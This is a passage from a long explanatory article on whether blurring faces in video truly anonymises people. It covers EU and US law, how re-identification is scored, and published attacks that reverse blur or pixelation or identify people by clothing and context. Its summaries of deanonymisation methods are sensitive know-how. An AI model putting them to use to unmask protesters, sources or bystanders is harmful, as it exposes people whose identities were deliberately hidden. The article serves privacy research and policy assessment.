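# Does Blurring Faces in Video Anonymise People? Evidence from Clothing, Body Shape, Movement and Scene

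## What face blurring does, and what anonymous means

Face blurring obscures faces in photographs and video to keep viewers from identifying the people shown. It is the most familiar form of redaction, which is any deliberate alteration of footage meant to hide who is in it. Redaction is face-only when an editor blurs, pixelates, covers or replaces the face and leaves the rest of the frame unchanged. The person's clothing, build, walk, companions and surroundings remain visible, and their voice remains audible unless someone also alters the soundtrack.

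Newsrooms blur the faces of confidential sources, children and bystanders. Police forces blur faces before they release body-camera footage, which often shows victims and witnesses. Google and other street-imagery firms use software to blur faces in images of whole cities. Publishers of research datasets use similar tools, particularly when they release street recordings for work on self-driving cars. Aufschläger, Shoeb and colleagues (2025) warn in *Following the Clues* that such recordings contain identifying information well beyond faces. An editor can check every frame of a two-minute news report by eye, but a firm with millions of street images has to rely on the software.

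### How software redacts a face

Most tools work in three steps. First, a detector, usually a neural network trained on pictures of faces, scans each frame and returns a rectangle around every face it finds, with a confidence score. The operator sets the minimum score for blurring. If it is too low, the tool also blurs objects such as hubcaps and posters, and if it is too high, the tool misses faces in profile, in shadow or far from the camera. Next, a tracker joins the rectangles from frame to frame, so that the face stays covered when the detector briefly loses it. Without tracking, a detector that finds a face in 99% of frames would leave it visible in 15 of the 1,500 frames in a minute of video at 25 frames per second, and anyone could see it by pausing on one of them. Finally, the tool alters the pixels inside each rectangle.

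Software can obscure a face in several ways. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve. A wider curve gives a stronger blur. Pixelation divides the face into square blocks and fills each with its average colour, so 16-pixel blocks reduce a face 96 pixels wide and 96 high to 36 patches of colour. Both methods keep some information from the original, which is why researchers have had some success in matching or reconstructing blurred faces. Solid fill covers the face with one colour and keeps only its position and rough size. Synthetic replacement uses a generative model to paint in a new face, often at the same angle and with the same expression, so that the footage looks natural and stays useful for tasks such as training a pedestrian detector.

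Outside the rectangle, a weak blur and a perfect solid fill leave exactly the same picture.

### Linking, attribute inference and naming

Suppose a woman joins a protest march in a yellow jacket with a heron painted by hand on the back. A broadcaster films her, blurs her face and airs ten seconds of the footage. A viewer might learn three kinds of thing about her.

The viewer might see another clip, filmed at a railway station that evening, in which someone wearing the same jacket crosses the concourse. Linking means concluding that both clips show the same woman. The viewer then knows something about her movements but not who she is. The conclusion may be wrong, since she could have lent the jacket to a friend.

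Attribute inference means deducing facts about her from what a single clip shows. She carries a placard against the closure of a particular hospital ward and wears a staff lanyard, so she probably works at the hospital. Her build and posture suggest an age range, and the banner she walks behind has a town's name on it.

Naming attaches a real-world identity to her, and it can happen in several ways. If a craft fair has posted a photograph of the jacket with its owner's name in the caption, a viewer can learn her name by linking the clip to that photograph. Inferred attributes can also narrow the candidates to one, for example if only one of the ward's few staff lives in that town. Or a colleague may see the broadcast and recognise her immediately.

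Studies often report success at linking or attribute inference as "identification". Whether someone could get from either to a name depends on what other information they have, such as tagged photographs or knowledge of who was at the march. Researchers call this auxiliary information.

### Who might try, and what they hold

A stranger with public tools has the footage, search engines and whatever people have posted openly. This is roughly the "motivated intruder" in the UK data regulator's test. The hard part is finding the craft-fair photograph among billions of others, which is easier if the person wore a distinctive jacket rather than a plain black coat.

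A neighbour, former partner or colleague can recognise someone without running a search, because they remember how perhaps a few hundred people dress and walk, and know which of them might go on a march. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, lists such people among those who might identify someone in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It describes them as often having limited access to the data but holding additional information that helps. In one of the worked examples, a research institute leaves relatives and friends out of its assessment because its table of patients is under tight security and is very unlikely to reach them. A broadcaster cannot reason that way, because everyone the woman knows may be watching.

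A platform or a state has the large gallery that the stranger lacks. A social network holds photographs that users have tagged with names, their contacts and often their locations. A police force or intelligence agency may hold identity photographs and camera recordings, and can use legal powers to demand more. The EDPB also lists investigative journalists, rogue employees, unethical companies and cybercriminals, though it accepts that not all of them are relevant in every case. It cautions against ruling anyone out for lack of motive, because motives are hard to demonstrate and change over time. It also expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of gathering scattered public information, which would somewhat reduce the stranger's disadvantage.

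### What the law means by anonymous

EU data-protection law does not apply to anonymous information. Article 4(1) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Someone may be identifiable directly or indirectly, through a name, a number, or factors specific to their physical, economic, cultural or social identity, among others. The definition does not mention faces. Under Recital 26, in the regulation's preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", by the organisation that holds the data or by anyone else, taking into account cost, time, available technology and technological developments. Footage is therefore anonymised only if nobody in it is identifiable by such means. The European Data Protection Board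 (EDPB) reads the case law as requiring the risk of identification to be insignificant in practice, though not zero.

The EDPB takes identification to mean distinguishing a person from others in a given context, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. It gives the example of live CCTV of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. The description "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" identifies that person without a face or a name. On this reading, a camera operator who can send a steward over to the woman with the heron on her back has identified her. Recorded footage is less clear-cut, because picking her out in last month's clip arguably changes nothing for her until somebody can find her again.

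The draft guidelines turn the idea into three criteria, and data that meet all of them are safely anonymous:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single individual.
- No Linkage: nobody can match the record to information about the same individual held elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion about a particular identifiable person that is liable to affect their rights or interests and that general knowledge would not have supplied.

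The last two correspond fairly closely to linking and attribute inference, while naming has no criterion of its own. Video in which only faces are redacted will often fail the first criterion, although failing a criterion only obliges the assessor to look further. The EDPB observes that re-identification tends to work best on data with many detailed attributes for each person, and a few seconds of high-definition footage can contain that much detail.

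A dataset as a whole is anonymous only if the protection works for everybody in it, so crowd footage with every face blurred can fail to be anonymous because one person is wearing a conspicuous jacket. However, an attack is effective only if the attacker can rely on its answers. The EDPB does not count a technique as effective if, for example, someone uses it to infer the salaries of all of an organisation's employees but can be confident only that one is right, without knowing which. All of this guidance is still in draft. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the public consultation, and the final text may differ.

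Whether data are anonymous can also depend on who holds them. The leading authority is a ruling of 4 September 2025 in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks. The agency had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning that nobody could link them to a person without separate information. According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the judges held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data in every case and for every person, and may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way of reversing the process. They also held that the agency's duty to tell people about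 the transfer had to be judged from its own position when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the two definitions of personal data are essentially identical and the findings apply equally to the GDPR, according to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025).

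A broadcaster that keeps the unblurred original is in much the same position as the agency. It can still identify the woman, so the blurred copy remains personal data in its hands even if a distant recipient could not identify her from it. The comparison is limited because an organisation that replaces names with codes can lock away the list that connects them. Anyone who has seen the woman wearing her jacket, or has a photograph of her in it, could connect the jacket to her, and nobody can prevent that.

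In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an addition to the definition of personal data in Article 4(1), as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed wording, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces, information would not be personal for an entity that cannot itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. A company that bought blurred street recordings could have relied on that even if local residents recognised people in them. The member states' negotiating position, announced on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it had not done when White wrote, so the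 2016 wording still applies.

Some rules do name the face. The safe harbour in the US health-privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital treat records as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifier and has no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. The list, in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, includes "full face photographic images and any comparable images". It ends with a catch-all for any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, which could well cover an unusual tattoo, so blurring the face may not be enough. The safe harbour therefore differs less from the European rules than its mention of faces suggests. The difference is greater for what the eCFR calls a limited data set, which hospitals may share for research, public health or health care operations. The list of identifiers to remove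 is shorter there, and it includes full-face images and biometric identifiers but has no catch-all. The recipient must instead sign an agreement not to identify anyone.

### How researchers score re-identification

Much of the evidence on what survives face blurring comes from person re-identification (re-ID), the computer-vision task of finding more images of a given person across cameras or times. A re-ID search compares one image, called the query, with a set of images called the gallery. In the procedure Aufschläger and colleagues describe, a network trained to give similar lists of numbers to images of the same person converts every image into such a list, and the software then ranks the gallery by similarity to the query. This links images of a person to each other, but it produces a name only if somebody has already put names to the gallery.

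For example, a gallery might hold ten images from other cameras at the march. Two show the woman in the heron jacket, two show a man with a red rucksack and six show other people. A researcher runs one query for the woman and one for the man.

| Query | Places of the two correct images | Top image correct? | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1st and 4th | Yes | (1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 75% |
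| Man | 2nd and 5th | No | (1/2 + 2/5) ÷ 2 = 45% |

Rank-1 is the share of queries whose top-ranked image shows the right person, here one in two, or 50%. Average precision also accounts for lower-ranked images. For each correct image in a query's ranking, the researcher calculates what fraction of the images ranked at or above it are correct, then averages those fractions. The mean over all queries is the mean average precision, or mAP, here 60 on a scale from 0 to 100.

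Neither number means much without the chance level, which is the score a random ordering would get. With two correct images among ten, a random ordering puts a correct one first 20% of the time and gets an mAP of about 37 on average, so an mAP of 60 would be only about 23 points above chance. Real galleries are far larger. Market-1501, a standard test set that researchers filmed with six cameras outside a supermarket, has 3,368 query images and a gallery of 19,732, with 750 people to find. A random pick would be right about once in 750 tries, so a Rank-1 of 50% would be several hundred times better than chance.

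These scores are hard to compare with the legal test for two reasons. First, tests such as Market-1501 are closed-set: the gallery is certain to contain the person sought. Someone searching for the protester faces an open-set problem, in which she may not be in the gallery at all and the top-ranked image may show someone else. Closed-set scores therefore overstate an attacker's chances. Second, the scores are averages, which can understate the risk to people who look distinctive. A recogniser with a Rank-1 of 20% may fail on four people in dark coats and succeed on the woman with the heron on her back. If her similarity score is also much higher than the others, the attacker knows which match to trust.

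## Attacks on the blurred face itself

Redaction can fail to hide a face in two ways. The altered pixels may keep enough of the original to identify the person, or the software may miss the face in some frames and leave it visible. The first failure depends mainly on the effect the editor chose, and the second on how well the software detected and tracked the face.

### What the altered pixels keep

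The weights in a Gaussian blur come from a kernel, a square grid that the software centres on each pixel in turn. A pixel i columns and j rows from the centre gets the weight

G(i, j) = 1/(2πσ²) × e^(−(i² + j²)/(2σ²))

where σ, the standard deviation, controls how quickly the weights fall off. Users usually choose only K, the width of the grid in pixels, which must be odd so that there is a centre pixel. The software libraries OpenCV and PyTorch then derive σ from a fixed rule, which Zhai, Wang and colleagues give in *Revelio*, their study of how to reverse blur:

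σ = 0.3 × ((K − 1)/2 − 1) + 0.8

For K = 81, the standard deviation of the blur is 0.3 × (40 − 1) + 0.8 = 12.5 pixels. A pixel 12.5 places from the centre would get about 61% of the central pixel's weight, and one at the edge of the grid, 40 places away, would get less than 1%.

Blur of this strength removes fine detail but not broad shapes. Light and dark stripes that repeat every 64 pixels keep 47% of their contrast, those that repeat every 32 pixels keep 5%, and those that repeat every 16 pixels keep too little for an ordinary image file to store. In a portrait 256 pixels wide, eyelashes and skin texture disappear, while skin tone, the hairline and the spacing of the eyes leave traces. Pixelation leaves block averages that differ from person to person. A 224-by-224-pixel portrait with 16-pixel blocks has 196 of these averages.

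A solid fill looks the same whoever is underneath, so there is nothing to reverse. Zhai and colleagues therefore recommend covering the whole face with a plain square. They also argue that blur stronger than K = 81 would make an attack harder but not impossible, because some information always remains. They did not test this claim, and it must fail once the blur is wide enough to reduce a face to nearly one colour, which thousands of people share.

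### Early attacks on pixelation and blur

Video gives an attacker many slightly different views of the same face. Pixelation software normally fixes its grid of blocks to the frame, so when the head or the camera moves, each block averages a slightly different patch of skin. *Getting the Face Behind the Squares* (Cavedon, Foschini and Vigna, 2011) treated every block in every frame as one equation, with the brightness of the original pixels as the unknowns. Blocks 8 pixels wide can sit in 64 positions relative to the face, and a clip that includes all 64 would in principle determine every pixel. Rounding and camera noise rule out an exact solution, so the researchers searched for the image that best fitted all the averages, with a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

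They tried this on ten seconds of hand-held video, 300 frames of one face behind 8-pixel blocks. About 50 frames fitted badly, including some in which the subject blinked. After they dropped these, the face was recognisable by eye. The method used no database and no model of what faces look like, so the detail came from the footage. But it only worked if the subject kept still against the background and the camera did little more than pan or tilt slightly, and video compression interfered with it. TechSpot reported a more recent demonstration, from 2025, that did not involve a face. The developer Jeff Geerling offered $50 to anyone who could identify what he had pixelated in a test clip, and viewers uncovered it with free software.

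An attacker can also skip reconstruction and train a recogniser directly on obscured faces. This is the simplest form of adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains or tunes a recogniser on images redacted by the same method. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) took ten photographs each of 40 people, turned them into videos and blurred the faces with YouTube's own tool. They trained a small neural network on eight photographs of each person and tested it on the other two. It picked the right person 57.75% of the time, against 2.5% for guessing, although the researchers could not recognise anyone. On the faces of 530 celebrities, pixelated into 16-pixel blocks, it was right 57.56% of the time, against 0.19% for guessing and 75.49% on the clear photographs.

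These were closed-set tests, and the neural network was trained on about 115 labelled photographs of each celebrity. A stranger rarely has that many photographs of a private person, though a social media company might.

### Reversing the alteration

Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022), in *Fantômas*, tested a single general-purpose attack against 15 methods of obscuring faces and found that 11 were at least partly reversible. They trained a neural network on pairs of clear and obscured photographs of 4,500 celebrities, used it to restore obscured photographs of 300 others, and gave the results to ordinary face recognisers that held clear photographs of those 300.

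They distinguish inversion from reconstruction. Inversion undoes the operation, so a network that learns how a tool shuffled the blocks of an image can put them back almost perfectly. Reconstruction fills gaps using what the network has learned about faces, for example that the two eyes are usually the same colour. Blur and pixelation are vulnerable to reconstruction because averaging obscures the identifying information without removing it. The blur in these tests was fairly light, with K = 29 on faces 224 pixels wide.

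All four methods that resisted reversal overwrite the face. Two blend it with nine similar faces, and two replace it with a synthetic one. Recognisers identified no more than 15% of people after attempted reversal. Replacement may still reveal identity if the generator works from the original face. *HYDRO* (2026), which proposes its own replacement method, warns that generated faces can contain identifiable traces that an attacking model could exploit.

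Revelio, the system that Zhai and colleagues built, works on much heavier blur. An earlier version of the study appeared in June 2025 as *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*. The researchers blurred a reference database of 28,000 labelled photographs of 6,084 celebrities and trained a diffusion model to restore the clear originals. A diffusion model generates an image by removing random noise step by step, and this one uses the blurred photograph as a guide at every step.

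Because the noise is random, each run produces a somewhat different face. Revelio therefore restores the same photograph 50 times, and after each run a face recogniser finds the closest match in the database. Revelio selects the person matched most often, then retrieves that person's other photographs and tunes the diffusion model on them to sharpen the final picture.

The researchers tested it on 97 new photographs of 50 people who had other photographs in the database. They also tried a recogniser trained on blurred faces, a retrained version of the Fantômas network, and three general face-restoration models (DifFace, GFP-GAN and PULSE).

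| Attack | Correct at K = 37 | Correct at K = 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recogniser, no restoration | 38.1% | 0% |
| Recogniser trained on blurred faces | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| Fantômas, retrained | 35.0% | 8.0% |
| DifFace | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| GFP-GAN | 26.8% | 1.0% |
| PULSE | 0% | 0% |
| Revelio | 100% | 95.9% |

At a blur setting of K = 81, Revelio identified 93 of the 97 photographs. It could put names to them only because the reference photographs came with names. The attacker need not know K, since a separate model estimated it with an average error below 1. Compressing the blurred photographs as JPEG files defeated the attack at K = 37, but the model was right 88.7% of the time after the researchers retrained it on compressed images, so compression is not reliable protection against an attacker who adapts.

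The test favoured the attacker by providing many reference photographs of each person, with an average of 19 and a minimum of 12. The attack was less accurate with only three to five photographs per person, although Zhai and colleagues do not say by how much.

To handle people outside the database, Revelio rejects the best match if it is not close enough. The researchers tested this on 97 photographs of 91 such people at K = 81. The system flagged 92% of these photographs as absent from the database, but it also wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs of people who were in it. Overall accuracy was 90%. The researchers appear to have chosen the cut-off using the same photographs, so the true accuracy may be a little lower.

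Even at that rate, most matches could be wrong in an open-set search. If an attacker ran 1,000 blurred faces from a street and ten of the people were in the database, Revelio would accept about nine of those ten, along with about 79 of the 990 who were not in it. Roughly nine in ten of its matches would therefore be wrong. Auxiliary information that narrowed the set of possible people would reduce that share.

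Revelio still restores a face when the person is absent from the database, and a friend or colleague might recognise it. On a face recogniser's measure of difference from the original photograph, the original scores 0 and the blurred version 1.50. Restored faces scored 0.86 for people correctly flagged as absent and 0.71 for people in the database, though the second figure is from before the final tuning. Zhai and colleagues call the restorations highly successful, but they did not test whether people who knew the subjects could recognise them from the restored faces.

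### Recovered and invented faces

A sharp, lifelike face is poor evidence that an attack has worked. Many different faces look almost the same once blurred, and a generative model can produce any one of them. PULSE did this in the Revelio tests. At K = 37, its faces were slightly further from the real person than the blurred photographs were (1.37 against 1.32 on the same measure), and none led to a correct identification. GFP-GAN's restorations were also harder to identify than the unrestored blurred photographs.

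Todt and colleagues found something similar with black bars over the eyes. Recognisers did better on the barred photographs than on those where the network had added new eyes, presumably because wrong eyes cause more recognition errors than missing ones.

How well a face can be restored depends on how much information survives the blurring. Shuvi, Fish and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Alignment for Face De-pixelization*, trained a network to restore pixelated video of people talking to the camera. With 16 × 16 blocks across the head, the results resembled the real speakers. With 8 × 8 blocks, the network still produced plausible faces with roughly the right expressions, but they looked less like the speakers. The reported identity scores are probably too high, because the researchers used the same face-recognition network to train the system and to score it.

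Revelio first restores a face using the blurred photograph and what the model has learned about faces in general. Tuning then adds detail from other photographs of the person the system has already picked as the match. If the system has picked the wrong person, tuning makes the picture look more like that person, so the final picture cannot independently confirm the match. People who share such pictures may not know this. In January 2026, social-media users circulated AI-generated "unmasked" faces of a masked US immigration officer.

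### From portraits to moving video

Nearly all of this evidence comes from portraits. Most people in the main Revelio test looked straight at the camera, and their faces filled much of a 256-pixel image. Accuracy at K = 81 fell to 70.6% on lower-quality photographs, even though the researchers chose only front-facing people for that test. In street video, a face on the far pavement might be only 40 pixels wide, with about one-fortieth as many pixels in total. Motion and compression will have removed some of the detail before anyone redacts it. Shuvi and colleagues' network also performed poorly on heads at extreme angles.

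The same blur setting also hides a small face far better than a large one. A σ of 12.5 is about 5% of the width of a 256-pixel portrait but 31% of the width of a 40-pixel face. *CityGuessr* (2024), a dataset of videos from cities around the world, used K = 63 and σ = 21 for faces of every size. That would reduce a distant pedestrian's face to a patch of colour but leave much more detail in the face of somebody close to the camera. A tool that scales the blur to the size of the face avoids this problem.

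A portrait attack has only one image to work with, while an attack on video can use several frames. In Shuvi and colleagues' tests, likeness improved sharply when the network used five neighbouring frames instead of one, and more slowly with more than five. Zhai and colleagues did not test Revelio on video, so it is unclear whether the extra frames would make up for the smaller, rougher faces in video. The risk is probably greatest in an interview, where a source sits close to a steady camera for several minutes.

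### Missed frames

An attacker needs none of these attacks if the software leaves the face uncovered in even one usable frame. A 30-second clip at 25 frames per second has 750 frames. If the software misses the face in each frame with probability p, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one exposed frame is 1 − (1 − p)^750. To keep that chance below 5%, the software could miss the face in no more than about one frame in 14,600.

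A detector that misses a face in one frame is more likely to miss it in the next, because whatever caused the miss usually lasts. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a dataset of workplace video from body-worn cameras, lists steep viewing angles, distance, hands and tools in front of the face, and blur from head movement as causes. *MIRAGE* (2026), a system that hides bystanders' whole bodies in smart-glasses video, also detected people less well while the wearer's head was moving. *Smart City Intersections* (2022) checked its blurred street video by eye and found that its models consistently missed particular kinds of case.

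The last column below assumes the same miss rates but groups the missed frames into runs of 15 (0.6 seconds) that start at random points.

| Miss rate per frame | Average exposed frames per clip | Chance of exposure, independent misses | Chance of exposure, runs of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.75 | 53% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 0.075 | 7% | 0.5% |

Clustering leaves more clips with no exposed faces, but when a face does appear, it stays visible long enough for a viewer to notice without pausing. It also spreads the risk unevenly between people. The software may never blur someone who walks through the whole shot in profile, even if it blurs everyone else in every frame.

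Published miss rates for current tools are well above those in the lower rows. On driving images, *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) reports face coverage of 96.6% for deface, an open-source face blurrer, and 97.1% for FM-Anonymize. A third tool, UrbanAnonymizer, left more than a fifth of the face area exposed on 17% of the faces it found. These figures come from single frames, without tracking, which would cover some of what the tools missed. Many of the missed faces were turned away or less than 8 pixels across, and few viewers could recognise anyone from those.

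Harder footage gives much worse results. *RoboCap-10k* reports that RetinaFace, a widely used detector, found between 1% and 7% of faces 24 to 32 pixels across. The project's own detector, trained on about 1,000 hours of similar video, found between 51% and 70%. RetinaFace should do better on ordinary street video, because the cameras in *RoboCap-10k* had fisheye lenses and often looked down on people. *CityGuessr* and the video dataset *InFlux++* (2026) both used RetinaFace to find the faces to blur. *InFlux++* ran it at three resolutions because zooming changed the size of the faces too much for one.

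Trying to detect the smallest faces causes many more false alarms. In the driving tests, removing FM-Anonymize's 8-pixel minimum caught a few more faces but produced about five times as many false alarms. Tracking adds fewer false alarms. *RoboCap-10k* tracks faces both forwards and backwards through the video and enlarges the blurred area, but tracking cannot help with a face that the detector never finds.

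Missed faces can also be left out of the statistics. *OpenVeil* (2026), a tool for masking people in video datasets, has a coverage figure that counts only people found by the software or a human reviewer, so it omits anyone both missed. *OpenVeil* points out that a reviewer who checks only the detections cannot discover people the software never detected. In *CityGuessr*, the manual check covered only the first frame with detected faces in each video and was meant to remove false or unclear detections. To find the missed faces, someone has to watch the redacted footage itself.

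## Experiments that hide the face and test recognition from clothing and surroundings

Even if software covers every face in every frame so well that nobody can restore it, the rest of the person is still visible. Several teams have tested whether a recogniser can still identify people after their heads or faces are hidden in large sets of photographs. Its success depends mostly on whether the attacker's reference pictures come from the same occasion as the photograph being identified.

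### Naming people in photo albums

In *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media*, Oh and colleagues (2016) imagined a photo-sharing service whose users tag some of the people in their pictures. Each tag links a head to a profile, so a system that picks the right tag has named the person, or at least found their account.

The photographs came from Flickr albums in a dataset called PIPA (People In Photo Albums), which has about 40,000 pictures of about 2,000 people in settings such as weddings, conferences and holidays. *Beyond Frontal Faces* (2015), which introduced the dataset, reports that only 52% of the people in it have a sharp frontal face suitable for recognition, so even an attacker with unredacted albums often has to rely on something else. Oh and colleagues tested their system on about 600 people. On average, each person had about ten tagged photographs and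 about ten more in which the system had to identify them. The team used photographs of other people to train the neural networks that extract features from the pictures.

The recogniser uses a box around the head to locate the body. It then computes 17 sets of features, each a list of 4,096 numbers, from the head, the body and the whole scene, and joins them into one list of nearly 70,000 numbers. For each tagged person, a simple classifier trained on that person's tagged photographs scores how well the list fits. The design comes from an earlier recogniser, described in *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2015). The expanded version of that study, *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2017), gives the example of a surfer in an unusual pose. The system failed to identify her from head and body features alone, but succeeded when it also used attributes such as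 age and gender.

Oh and colleagues hid heads with black fill, white fill or a blur chosen to resemble YouTube's. They covered the whole head, which is a stricter test than covering only the face and leaving most of the hair visible. They also retrained the neural networks on pictures redacted in the same way, which makes this an adaptive attack. For photographs taken on different days, retraining raised accuracy from 23.5% to 28.8% with blur, but only from 14.0% to 14.7% with black fill, presumably because a black box contains nothing to learn from.

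### The same event and different days

The team ran every test in two versions. In the "within events" version, the tagged photographs mostly came from the same event as the untagged photograph, so the person usually wore the same clothes in the same place. In the "across events" version, the tagged photographs came from different days than the untagged one. The validation figures below are for the recogniser working on single photographs. The test figures cover different people and are for the full system, which also compares photographs with each other. Each row gives results for one treatment, applied to every head in both tagged and untagged photographs.

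| Heads | Validation, within events | Validation, across events | Test, within events | Test, across events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 91.5% | 47.4% | 86.4% | 51.1% |
| Blurred | 86.7% | 28.8% | 79.2% | 36.0% |
| Black fill | 80.9% | 14.7% | 71.3% | 23.9% |
| Always guessing the most common person | 1.04% | 4.65% | 0.78% | 1.97% |

Within an event, putting a black box over every head lowered the full system's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, but the system still identified seven people in ten. Across events, the black boxes more than halved its accuracy. Oh and colleagues describe blacking out all heads as the only truly effective measure they tested across events, though the system was still right about 12 times as often as guessing would be.

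The gap between the two versions is probably larger than the table shows. Fewer people had photographs from several days, so the test across events had only 199 candidates, compared with 581 within events, which made the test across events easier.

Tags from the same event helped the system more than seeing a person's head did. It named people 51.1% of the time when their heads were visible in every photograph but all the tags came from other days, and 71.3% of the time when every head was blacked out but there were tags from the same event. A wedding guest who doesn't want to be recognised would therefore do better to stop friends tagging them in any pictures from that day than to black out their head in all of them.

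Tagging more photographs of a person helps less when those photographs come from a different event than the one being tested. On the validation set, with heads blacked out, increasing the number of tagged photographs per person from 1.25 to 10 raised accuracy from 57.3% to 80.9% within events, but only from 11.4% to 14.7% across events.

The experiment cannot show that clothing accounts for all of this. The place, the light and the companions usually change from one day to another along with the clothes, and the recogniser used the scene as one of its cues. It could have used a familiar background to narrow the candidates to the people at a particular party, then used clothing to identify one of them. Clothing also fails to distinguish people at events where everyone dresses alike, as *Beyond Frontal Faces* notes of sports and military events.

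### How a clear photograph undoes the protection

The full system can name someone whose head is hidden, and whom it has never seen in those clothes, by using other photographs in the same album. It chooses names for all the people in the album together, looking for the set of names Y with the highest score:

score(Y) = (1/|V|) Σ φ(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) + (α/|E|) Σ 1[Yᵢ = Yⱼ] ψ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

Here Xᵢ is one appearance of a person and Yᵢ is the name proposed for it. The first sum runs over all |V| appearances, and φ is the single-photo recogniser's confidence in each name. The second sum runs over |E| pairs of appearances. The team fine-tuned a separate network on the tagged photographs to estimate ψ, the probability that both appearances in a pair are of the same person, from their heads and bodies. A pair adds to the score only if both appearances get the same name, and the weight α is 100. The system ignores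 pairs from different albums and pairs with ψ below 0.5.

Suppose an album contains two pictures of Anna, the woman in the heron jacket from the protest march. Her head is blacked out in one and visible in the other. All her tagged photographs come from other days, when she wore different clothes. For the picture with her head hidden, the recogniser gives Anna a score of 0.10 and a stranger called Beth 0.15, so the recogniser alone would choose Beth. For the clear picture, it gives Anna 0.90 and Beth 0.02. Because the jacket is the same in both pictures, the matching network puts the probability that they show the same person at 0.8.

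| Name for hidden picture | Name for clear picture | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Beth | Anna | (0.15 + 0.90)/2 = 0.525 |
| Beth | Beth | (0.15 + 0.02)/2 + 100 × 0.8 = 80.085 |
| Anna | Anna | (0.10 + 0.90)/2 + 100 × 0.8 = 80.5 |

The jacket links the two pictures, and the visible face supplies the name for both. Neither would have been enough alone.

In the across-events test, black fill over only the head to be identified limited the single-photo recogniser to 19.6% accuracy. Comparing photographs within the album raised this to 35.0%. When every head was blacked out, the comparison helped much less, and the system reached 23.9%. The pattern for blur was similar, with 41.4% accuracy when one head was blurred and 36.0% when all were. When only one head was hidden, the person's head stayed visible in all their other photographs, so the results do not show how much a single clear picture contributes,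 although the method needs only one.

Oh and colleagues also replaced the matching network with perfect knowledge of which pictures showed the same person. Accuracy across events on the validation set then reached 53.8% when the other heads were visible, but only 19.9% when all heads were blacked out. So even perfect linking within an album adds little if the person cannot be identified in any of the linked pictures.

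A broadcaster may therefore fail to anonymise someone even if it redacts its own footage carefully. A bystander's clear photograph from the same afternoon can show the same jacket, and the broadcaster has no control over that photograph.

These tests were closed-set, meaning that everyone to be named had tagged photographs. A real service would also have to handle people with no tags. On the other hand, Oh and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the threat because their system used only the pictures themselves, while a service would also have times, locations and comments. Their neural networks are also a decade old.

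### How re-identification software compares people

Most later experiments use re-ID software to test linking. For each picture, the software computes an embedding, a list that may contain a few hundred or a few thousand numbers.

A network learns to produce useful embeddings from pictures sorted by person. A common training method takes three pictures at a time: an anchor, another picture of the same person, and a picture of someone else. It then calculates a penalty called the triplet loss,

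loss = max(0, d(anchor, same person) − d(anchor, other person) + m)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin. Suppose the anchor shows a man in a grey coat from the front. His back view is at a distance of 0.9 and a stranger in a similar coat is at 0.7. With a margin of 0.3, the loss is 0.9 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.5. Training adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this for many thousands of combinations. The loss reaches zero once the stranger is at least 0.3 further away than the man's own back view.

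A network learns little from easy examples, so Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, picked the strangers whose embeddings were closest to the anchor. Many systems combine the triplet loss with other losses. Aufschläger and colleagues add one that trains the network to identify the correct training person, and another, with a small weight, that pulls each person's embeddings towards a common centre.

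After training, the software needs no further labels to rank the gallery. It ranks by the distance between embeddings or by their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The people in the test are different from those in training, so the network has learned a general way of telling people apart, and an attacker can use it on people it was not trained on.

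The loss does not refer to faces, so the network uses whatever separates the training people most reliably. If each person wears the same clothes in every picture, that will often be clothing. Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026), in *StablePrivacy*, describe the type and colour of clothing as the cues that re-ID models use.

### Blurring faces in pedestrian images

In *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020), Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues tested how blurring faces in five sets of pedestrian images affected six re-identification models. The images came from places such as university campuses, a supermarket entrance and an airport in Cleveland. They ran each model with the original images throughout, with blurring only at the test stage, and with blurring in both training and testing.

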